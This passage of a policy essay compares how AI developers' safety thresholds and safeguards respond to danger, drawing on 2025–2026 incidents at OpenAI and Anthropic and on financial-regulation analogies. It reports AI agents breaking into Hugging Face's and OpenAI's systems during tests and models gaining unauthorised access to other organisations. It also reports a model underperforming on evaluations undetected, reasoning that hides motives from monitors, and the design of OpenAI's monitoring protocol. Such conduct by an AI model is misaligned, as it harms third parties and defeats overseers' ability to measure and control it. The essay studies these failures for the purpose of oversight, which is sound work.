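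Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have seemed at the time. Security staff see many alerts, and an agent that behaves oddly during a hacking test may be doing roughly what the testers asked. But a team inside the company had seen similar behaviour in May, which weakens this defence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the gap between noticing and acting as the most revealing part of OpenAI's account.

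The case resembles what GAO found when it studied bank watch lists. Examiners saw trouble long before banks failed, but no rule required them to act. OpenAI's framework set thresholds only for a model's capabilities, so the on-call staff had no published trigger to apply to an alert about a model's behavior.

OpenAI took four to seven days after the breach to discover its own role. This observation lag was embarrassing because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was the source. Axios reports that on 19 July, three days after that announcement, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report when it disclosed its role, and said on 29 July that the research groups METR and Redwood Research were helping to assess the models' behaviour.

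Outside experts soon asked whether the models had passed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which would have required a halt to development. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) quoted several who thought they had. Calvin said the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the breach might not have demonstrated the most severe kind.

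OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. In August it said it had assessed its earlier models, including the released one that took part in the breach, as High. The break-in at another company therefore did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. The definition requires success against "many" well-defended systems and flaws of every severity, which is hard to meet with a single event, even a serious one.

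The breach also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, which seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had cited in explaining why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need further safeguards. Johnston asked where those safeguards were now. Five months after the Midas Project's complaint, there was still no agreed reading of the text. An agreed reading may not have prevented the breach, however. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its released products would have stopped the models, so part of the problem was that it had not applied them during testing.

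### Astra

OpenAI acted much faster on its next warning. In early August it was evaluating Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had also told the White House it would delay the release.

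OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had already stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the breach. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label, and announced that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

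Confirmation therefore came 25 days after the announcement. Astra had a perfect score on one public hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tried the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. If OpenAI had waited for these results before tightening security, Astra would have spent most of August under weaker controls.

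Astra comes closest to meeting the standard in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI had published the threshold in advance, the tests eventually showed a clear crossing, and the company documented its response. But the breach makes it hard to credit the threshold alone for the pause. OpenAI had already begun to slow its research for security reasons, and public scrutiny of the cyber incident gave it unusually strong reasons to take a cyber evaluation seriously. Nobody can tell whether the same test result would have led to the same pause in June.

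Acting as a precaution also let OpenAI choose a milder response. A formal finding that Astra was Critical would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. While OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out, it paused some activities and continued others. It made the formal designation four days after the large training run had resumed and two days before the release, so the designation confirmed a decision it had already carried out.

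OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. But an evaluation is a poor trigger for later thresholds if a model can hide its ability and has some reason to do so.

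### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The case of Anthropic's threshold for automated research was slower and more ambiguous. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a statement of 11 February 2026 in which the company said it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that later models would be close to the threshold. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the statement. This early warning led to a definite action, although the action was more analysis.

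METR's March review of that report, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based part of its confidence on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for several weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it arrives only after release, so it can't help decide whether to release a model. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR asked Anthropic to report evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators".

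Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

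Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

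This criticism is serious because a method that rates risk as low is a useful indicator only if it would give a different rating when risk is high. If limited ability keeps the models safe, that protection weakens with every new model, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would show when it was gone. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

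Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a deeper investigation, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their findings came out on 5 November with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

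METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to extracts reprinted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop it during the next twelve months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

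The numbers do not settle whether the threshold has been reached. The range includes values well below a doubling, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall capabilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. However, Anthropic's definition allows it to act on an expected doubling, so it does not have to wait until the whole range is above a doubling.

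If the July models crossed the threshold, the public did not learn that this was plausible until 16 weeks later. At twice the normal pace, about seven months' worth of normal progress would have occurred in that time. Outsiders could hardly have noticed sooner, because the company's released models lag behind its internal ones. When METR included newer internal models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that this material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

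### Where the time went

The intervals below run from the first dated sign to the first dated response or finding. Some are approximate because the sources give only a month or a week.

| Case | Start | End | Interval | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology filters for Anthropic's contractors | Activation, May 2025 | Contractors covered, April 2026 | 11 months | Incomplete action |
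| OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks | Forecast, November 2025 | Safeguards, 5 February 2026 | About 3 months | No model had passed all the tests |
| Extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Complaint, by 10 February 2026 | Still in dispute, 25 July | Over 5 months | Disputed wording |
| Hugging Face breach | First observation, late May | Breach, week of 13 July | 6 to 7 weeks | Human decision |
| Astra, precautionary step | Conclusion, 6 August | Announcement and pauses, 7 August | 1 day | |
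| Astra, formal designation | Announcement, 7 August | Designation, 1 September | 25 days | Slow evidence |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Models of 15 July | METR's finding, 5 November | 16 weeks | Slow evidence, redactions |

Evidence that arrived slowly was the most common difficulty, but it did the least visible harm because the developers often acted before they had proof. In biology and with Astra, determining whether the threshold had been crossed was slow, but the developers were already putting the main safeguards in place. This worked because the safeguards were manageable. Precaution is much harder to sustain if a trigger requires a long halt in development, as OpenAI's threshold for fully automated research does.

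The delay that most clearly did harm came from a human decision. Staff already had the alert on 27 June, so faster tests would not have changed what happened. The harm from disputed wording is harder to assess. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex lasted for months, but the released model did not cause the later breach, and better protection for internal testing might have mattered more than the correct reading of the disputed sentence.

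All of these cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of the dates come from the companies themselves. They chose what to disclose and when, and outside reviewers depend on their permission. Mother Jones notes that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. Both companies have also published things that embarrassed them, including the June decision and the gap in the biology filters. But the record cannot show how often staff at either company ignored an alert that had no consequences.

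When a model passes a threshold unnoticed, there is no record of it, so the closest evidence comes from incidents. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months.

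Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring about incidents of that kind, since intrusions leave traces in logs, but a model can become able to help a novice make a weapon without leaving any trace until somebody tests or misuses it. The average delay in the known cases therefore probably underestimates the average for all cases, because it omits those that nobody has detected. Bova and colleagues' weak tests appeared faster for the same reason when the crossings they missed were left out.

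### Whether conditions postponed the political argument

Some people who work on AI risk object to conditional promises on political grounds. They say that around 2023 the field had to choose between two messages for governments. It could argue that progress was already too fast and press for immediate limits, for example on the computing power used to train models, or it could ask governments and companies only to agree on what they would do if models became dangerous. Much of the field's money and talent went into the tests and policies that the conditional approach needed.

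The objection is that a condition makes agreement easy by putting off the disagreement. A politician who doubts that AI will ever be dangerous can support a rule for dangerous AI because the rule has no effect today. Advocates may mistake that support for belief in the danger and neglect the harder job of persuading anyone that it is real. When a model approaches the threshold, they have to start that argument from the beginning, with less time. A political argument that could have taken place before the trigger becomes part of the decision lag after it.

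Anthropic's own assessment supports part of this. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it admitted that using its thresholds to create consensus "did not play out in practice", although they had some effect. Uncertainty was enough to justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak political argument for imposing costs on everyone else. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that politicians had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth.

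Defenders of conditional promises reply that support for slowing AI was scarce however it was proposed, and that campaigns for an immediate pause achieved even less. They also doubt that a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile, because it would have prevented little danger when models were still weak and would have kept researchers from studying more capable ones. Meanwhile, testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards changed how companies behaved. Anthropic points to the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own, and to laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such frameworks.

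The critics answer that an immediate pause is the wrong comparison. They say governments could have slowed progress without a sudden stop by making developers liable for harm, requiring audits, or restricting new data centres. The critics also argue that conditional promises contributed little to the laws that did pass, because those laws impose duties on large developers from the day they take effect, whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold.

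The biology safeguards of 2025 and the Astra pauses were real actions that followed published thresholds, so the critics' claim that conditional promises came to nothing is weak. Their political claim has more support. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds, and none of the crossings in 2025 or 2026 automatically led to a government measure. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within about six weeks, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

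That comparison can't show what an earlier campaign for direct regulation would have achieved, and the defenders may be right that it would have failed. But advocates could also have combined the two approaches by asking for a conditional rule while arguing openly that the condition would soon be met. That would have made the rule harder to pass but the response easier to defend once the condition was met.

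## Designs that shorten the delay

How far a danger grows past its threshold depends on the total delay divided by the doubling time. A better design therefore has to shorten or anticipate one of the five lags, or slow the danger's growth during the delay. Eight designs do this, and all of them have drawbacks, usually more false alarms.

### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold mainly makes up for the action lag by getting engineers and committees started before the danger arrives. Their work still takes as long, so the margin between the threshold and the danger has to be wide enough for the response to be ready in time.

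Anthropic's 2023 policy measured this margin in effective computing power. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase, and designed the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model that fell just short of triggering one test would have almost four times as much effective computing power by the next, leaving a factor of about 1.5 before the dangerous level. At the ninefold yearly growth used as an example earlier, a model would grow by that factor in about ten weeks. Testing would take up part of this time, and the safeguards had to be ready within the rest.

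Early warnings have been more reliable than the responses to them. American examiners put most failing banks on a watch list long before they collapsed, but the list did not require the examiners to act. The Bank of England's 7 percent unemployment threshold, set half a point early, worked better because crossing it at least required the committee to reconsider its policy.

Some indicators are available very early. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes computing power as an early proxy for capabilities. The forum, an industry body, considers capability thresholds a better proxy for risk. Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding which safeguards it needs.

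A danger that nobody can test for gets no early warning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for formally tracking a risk, including that it be measurable. Long-range autonomy did not meet all five, so OpenAI made it a research topic without its own threshold. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute ten months later centred on this ability.

Any early-warning threshold relies on a forecast of how fast the danger is growing, and its main drawback is that the developer may put safeguards in place too soon. In the earlier example, the developer set its threshold at 21 percent of the dangerous level to gain nine months. If the doubling time then lengthened from 4 months to 8, the danger would arrive after 18 months, and the developer would have run its safeguards for nine months without needing them. If the doubling time shortened to 3 months, the safeguards would be about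 two months late.

### Triggers on forecasts

A trigger can also be based explicitly on a forecast, so that the promised action falls due when the danger is likely to arrive within the time the response takes. This removes the observation lag, and it is the only one of the eight designs that deals directly with a long effect lag, which matters most to central banks.

If the Federal Reserve had acted on its own June 2021 projections, it would have raised its rate nine months sooner. The European Central Bank had a forecast condition but raised its rate later than the Federal Reserve because its forecast was wrong. The Bank of England's unemployment forecast was wrong by more than two years in the other direction. Forecasts of AI progress have recently been too low. thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's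 team did not expect substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about 1.9 times as fast.

A forecast trigger works better with a probability than with a single best guess. The European Central Bank's forecast of 2024 inflation rose from 1.9 percent in March 2022 to 2.1 percent in June, which moved its 2 percent condition from unmet to met. If such forecasts typically miss by about one percentage point, the chance of inflation at or above 2 percent rose only from 46 to 54 percent. A rule set to trigger at a 40 percent chance would have triggered in March.

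The probability of harm that should trigger a response depends on what the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. If it costs 10 and would prevent 24 of harm, it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 10/24, or about 42 percent, leaving aside the value of waiting for better information. A rule based on the most likely outcome would not trigger a response at 45 percent, even though the response would be worthwhile.

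Forecast triggers are less credible because outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can a published figure. A developer that would rather not act can also convince itself that the danger is further off. Using an outside forecaster, or the most worrying of several forecasts, would reduce that problem but produce more false alarms.

### Any-of conditions and escape clauses

A trigger that fires when any one of several conditions is met shortens the delay because it doesn't have to wait for confirmation from slower indicators. METR offers a template of this kind for developers whose models are still behind the frontier. The developer lists the conditions under which it can do without stronger measures. One condition concerns how its models compare with leading models of early 2024 and with human experts on cheap tests. Another is that the developer has not specially trained its models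 on chemical or biological data. Once any condition fails, the developer must run more intensive tests.

In this template a false alarm leads first to more testing, which is much less disruptive than stopping a release. This suits any-of triggers, which produce many more false alarms than triggers that require every condition. The evidence that any-of triggers save time comes mostly from arithmetic and from simulations of the Federal Reserve's 2012 thresholds, which permitted but did not require the bank to act.

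An escape clause can shorten the decision lag, but only if those who can invoke it are willing to. The Federal Reserve's 2020 clause named no particular event, so the Fed did not have to explain leaving it unused. The Bank of England specified its knockouts, which meant anyone could ask each quarter whether one had occurred.

A committee could go further and vote on its escape clause at every meeting, and publish its reasons. In September 2021, that would have made the Federal Reserve defend continuing to wait while its inflation forecasts were rising. But it would also have made the Fed's promise to wait less convincing from the start, and a central bank with its rate at zero needs people to believe that promise.

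Some escape clauses delay or weaken a response. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors an "escape hatch". The clause gives each company a reason to wait and see what the others do.

### Precautionary activation

Precautionary activation removes most of the confirmation lag by having a developer add safeguards unless tests show that the model is safe.

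Acting on a low probability can save a lot of time when tests are weak. Suppose testers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and an ordinary trigger requires 95 percent. The odds must then rise from 1:19 to 19:1, an increase of 5.9 in their natural logarithm. If the model has crossed the threshold, a monthly test with the modest information content used earlier (D = 0.5) adds 0.5 on average. Reaching 95 percent would therefore take about a year, a delay that a developer would avoid by acting at 5 percent.

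Anthropic and OpenAI have both shortened the delay by acting early. The time saved ranged from 25 days for Astra to at least nine months for Anthropic's biology safeguards, and no other design has savings as well documented. It is less clear how much harm the early action prevented.

Under this design, a developer that acts on a 5 percent chance will respond to a false alarm in up to 19 of every 20 borderline cases, which is tolerable only if the response causes fairly little expense and delay or is easy to reverse. For Astra, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its tighter security that month, and on 18 August many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the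 new systems first.

A company may be less willing to accept a false alarm that stops its main business. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, and asked whether financial ambitions would override the labs' safety concerns.

### Protection on by default

If protection is already in place when the danger arrives, no one has to notice the danger, confirm it, decide on a response and build it. The delays instead occur in relaxing the protection, because someone has to decide that it is safe to do so.

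Bank regulators have tried to shorten the delay with a version of the countercyclical capital buffer. The original buffer stays at zero until credit grows unusually fast, so it depends on an accurate reading of the credit-to-GDP gap. A "positive neutral" buffer is above zero even in ordinary times, typically at 1 or 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. Regulators can release the buffer in a day, although banks get up to a year to build it.

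The pandemic tested the idea in March 2020. The UK's buffer stood at 1 percent and was due to rise to 2 percent, the level the Bank of England had chosen for ordinary conditions. On 11 March, twelve days before the first national lockdown, the Bank cut the buffer to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden's regulator cut its own buffer from 2.5 percent to zero a few days later. The United States had no buffer to release because it had never raised its own above zero.

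Regulators could not have predicted a pandemic from any measure of credit growth, but they did not need to if a buffer was already in place. In 2022 the Basel Committee supported positive neutral buffers, which are set above zero in ordinary times, as a voluntary option. The UK returned its buffer to 2 percent in July 2023, and regulators in Australia, the Netherlands and Sweden have also adopted positive neutral levels.

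The episode is good evidence that regulators can release a buffer quickly, but weaker evidence that the release kept credit flowing. Governments were guaranteeing business loans and central banks were buying bonds in the same weeks, so the buffer's effect is hard to isolate. Holding more capital also does not correct a misleading capital ratio like Silicon Valley Bank's.

Banks pay for this protection every year, and may lend a little less or charge a little more as a result. In effect, the regulator accepts a small permanent cost so that it doesn't have to rely on a warning indicator.

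OpenAI moved partly in this direction in August 2026. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and reward, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model behaved as intended. Under an ordinary trigger, a company can carry on while evidence is slow to arrive, but under a protective default it has to wait, which gives it a reason to improve its tests. It also has a reason to accept weak evidence of safety, which is a serious problem if models can recognise a test and behave well during it.

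### Responses prepared in advance

Preparation shortens the action lag and, for governments, can also shorten the decision lag. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, building the safeguards before any trigger fired cut the total delay from nine months to five and halved the overshoot. Anthropic had its biology filters ready in 2025, but the eleven-month gap for its contractors' conversations shows that a prepared response can easily miss something.

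Laws take much longer to put in place than filters. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If a government starts drafting a law when a trigger fires and needs two years to bring it into effect, a danger that doubles every four months will have grown 64-fold by then. Drafting the law in advance, so that it needs only six months to pass and take effect, would limit that growth to 2.8-fold.

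Legislators can also write the trigger into law. Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment passes set levels, without a new vote in Congress. Congress has still added emergency programmes in most recessions since then, partly because the indicators used as triggers activated the extra benefits late or in too few states.

Employees of AI companies have asked for this kind of preparation. Their open letter of July 2026 called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, discussed it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*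 They argue for "low-regret" steps, meaning steps that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and put evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The law would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

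thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would have teeth. He cannot see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He adds that companies that have let evaluators in have not given them everything an employee could see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. A draft law that leaves these questions open would postpone the hardest part of the decision until after the trigger.

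Preparing a response is a small burden compared with halting development, and a false alarm does little harm if the response is never carried out. The larger risk is that people prepare for the wrong danger, as FDIC officials warned when GAO proposed new banking triggers.

### Continuous monitoring with a deadline for decisions

Tests before a release can miss what happens between one test and the next. Continuous monitoring shortens the observation lag from months to minutes, and a deadline limits the decision lag by setting what happens if nobody decides in time.

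OpenAI introduced such a system after the Hugging Face breach. Automated detectors monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a serious security violation, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

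The deadline makes uncertainty a reason to stop. If the new rule had been in force on 27 June, and that day's alert had counted as serious enough, staff would have had to either pause or show that the alert was false. This requirement would probably have stopped the evaluation more than two weeks before the breach.

A response deadline doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities. The June alert presumably came from a different tool. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. This is more robust than deciding case by case which models seem dangerous, but it still depends on ranking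 models correctly.

Part of the system reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. Monitoring also detects only what a model does, so it misses capabilities that nobody has asked the model to use.

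OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If it monitored half of its models' work, monitoring would add 10 percent to the computing power used to run them all. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose the share it actually monitors, and that a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

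The pauses are another drawback. In a hypothetical month when staff received 20 serious alerts and could not clear 2 of them in time, two six-hour pauses would take up 12 hours, or under 2 percent of the month. If alerts became common, the lost time would rise quickly, and staff would be more tempted to clear alerts without checking them properly. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for alerts received or pauses triggered, so the main argument for the rule is what it would have changed in June.

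### Pauses set by the calendar

A fixed-length pause does not need an indicator, so nobody can argue about whether one has fired. The pause gives people time to work through the five lags before the next model arrives, but it does not shorten any of them.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

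A delay at one company slows the danger much less than a general halt would. If a danger that doubles every four months stopped growing for six weeks, its level on any later date would be about 21 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model, while its competitors carried on. If that postponed the danger by three days (an invented figure), the level would be less than 2 percent lower.

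The delay may still do more for the model in question, because engineers get six more weeks to build safeguards for its weights before the model exists. If the safeguards would otherwise have been six weeks late, they will be ready on time.

A fourteen-day wait is shorter than the time good evidence has taken to gather. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm that Astra was Critical, and METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI had sped up its work. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would have been long enough for the Astra tests and, at the upper end, for METR's visit.

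Tech Trenches, a blog, objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and the company decides what counts as safety work. The objection is fair, but the blog also provides some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had told investors in an October share prospectus that it had "recently" put off pretraining a model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also places the decision at least five weeks before the essay presented it.

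Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although index funds were also having to buy them. Products already on sale were unaffected, so any harm will show up later, as a smaller lead.

Commenting on earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's 14-day wait is predictable, but outsiders cannot verify it and it does not cover the rest of the industry.

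### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

A developer that stops alone may fall behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It proposes that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

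The main indicator would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki made the case for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token in a text. Researchers then take text that the model has not seen, and look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the score is:

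log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent (e^(−0.99), a geometric average), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms as is usual. Pachocki connects the scores with abilities that appeared at each level:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
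| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities expected |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying within a limit on this and other measures until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The limit would be an early-warning threshold with a very short observation lag, because developers can measure the score during pretraining, before they know what the finished model can do.

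Setting the level is difficult for the same reason. Pachocki accepts that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear at 0.70. He also points out that text is never fully predictable, so the score has a floor. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so a threshold set slightly too low could trigger a response much too late.

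The score also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart. In those years, models learned to reason at length and became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected this change, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's plan to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

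Another obstacle is that scores are hard to compare between companies. Developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and both change the score. OpenAI measured its published scores on internal code that competitors do not have. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy. A shared set of secret test texts might solve part of this, if the companies could agree on who should keep it.

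OpenAI has already given up some competitive advantage for its proposal, because publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one. Until developers agree on both, the proposal has a possible indicator but no threshold or promised action.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below concern whether a design saves time in practice. Evidence that the time saved prevented harm is thinner for all eight.

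| Design | Lag it cuts | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-warning threshold | Action, by starting it sooner | Moderate: warnings often came early, but people ignored many of them | Safeguards that run before anyone needs them |
| Forecast trigger | Observation and effect | Mixed: it would have sped up the Federal Reserve but failed in the euro area | Wrong forecasts that outsiders cannot check |
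| Any-of conditions and escape clauses | Confirmation and decision | Weak: mostly simulations, and one prominent clause that went unused | More false alarms, less convincing promises |
| Precautionary activation | Confirmation | Strong: savings from 25 days to over nine months | Many unnecessary activations |
| Protection on by default | Observation, confirmation, decision and action | Moderate: fast releases in 2020, with an uncertain effect on lending | A permanent cost |
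| Responses prepared in advance | Action, and decision for laws | Moderate for safeguards, weak for draft laws | Preparation for the wrong danger |
| Monitoring with a deadline | Observation and decision | Weak so far: one case in which it would probably have helped | About 20 percent of the computing power monitored, plus pauses |
| Calendar pause | None, but it gives time for all of them | Weak: outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay, and it covers only one company | Lost ground to competitors |
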